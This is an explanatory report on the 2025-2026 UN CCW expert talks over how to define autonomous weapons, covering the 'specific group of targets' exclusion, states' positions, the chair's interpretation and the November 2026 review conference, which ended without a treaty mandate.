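For much of 2025, states argued over which verbs should define the weapons under discussion. The May draft covered weapons that can "select and engage" a target, and the chair explained that selecting included identifying. Some states wanted "identify" listed as a separate function. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 2*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, describes a related concern that a definition requiring a weapon to perform all the functions by itself would leave out many systems. The choice of verbs makes little difference for the missile in the flotilla case, because near the end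 of its flight it identifies ships, selects one and engages it.

The December draft restored "identify". The 2026 drafts then added the exclusion described earlier, for attacks in which personnel have determined the specific target or group of targets.

At the final session, which began on 31 August, the chair proposed changing "group of targets" to "specific group of targets". According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate, Bangladesh, Panama and Colombia preferred "group of specific targets". Bangladesh argued that the chair's version could let a weapon identify individual targets within a broader category, and that human control should extend to "determining the specific targets against which force may be applied".

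The three known warships seem to satisfy both versions, because each is a specific target that a person has identified and together they are a specific group. Bangladesh's wording would matter more if nobody had counted the ships in the flotilla, or if a fourth warship had joined unseen. The wording does not clearly require a person to decide which of the identified ships the missile will hit. Panama attributed the same wording to the ICRC, so even the ICRC's drafting proposal may allow the missile to choose within the group, although the ICRC objects more broadly to not knowing the target.

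South Korea agreed with the chair that putting "specific" before "targets" would be redundant, and Spain thought the existing text already implied the word. Ireland had a more basic objection to the exclusion, which it called a loophole, and warned that the longer a weapon operates in space and time, the more the operator's assessment of the target or group "degrades". Ireland, New Zealand and Panama supported a Brazilian proposal to tie the exclusion to the time and circumstances of the attack. This would address the main weakness of approving a group before a long flight, which is that the ships known at launch could scatter or be joined by others before the missile arrives.

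On the last day, before delegates adopted the report, the chair stated an interpretation for the record. According to the United Nations transcript, a "specific group of targets" means one that the personnel planning or carrying out the attack "have themselves determined", such as "a particular formation that the personnel identified". The exclusion does not apply if they have chosen only a category or class within which the weapon determines what to attack. This interpretation is very close to the directive's distinction between a particular flotilla and a type of target, and it would put the attack on three known warships outside the UN description of an autonomous weapon. The chair did not say how long the personnel's determination remains valid.

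The chair also insisted that the description depends on what a weapon can do, and noted that the group had not adopted proposals based on the weapon's purpose or primary function. This is hard to reconcile with an exclusion that depends on what the personnel decide. If the exclusion applies attack by attack, the same missile could fall outside the description when the crew fires it at three known ships and inside it when they send it to search for any frigate. The directive avoids this problem by classifying the missile by its intended use.

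States also interpret the report's references to human control differently. At the last day's meeting, Turkey said that these references create no new legal standard and should not be read as requiring constant, direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. A week later, at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia argued that states should choose their own forms and methods of control. Austria wanted humans always to remain in control and regretted that a few delegations had brought last-minute changes to the text. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch called the final report "significantly watered down" but saw a chance of stronger action at the review conference in November.

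That conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the experts' group can continue working on an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will not decide whether it should be binding until after the drafting. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers the technology. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument.

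*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft mandate changed overnight. At about two in the morning, it was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the change and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control.

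The chair's interpretation of "specific group of targets" is therefore on record but not binding, and states can reopen the wording when they resume work in 2027. Because they still decide by consensus, they cannot adopt a rule requiring a person to approve each ship unless the United States agrees.
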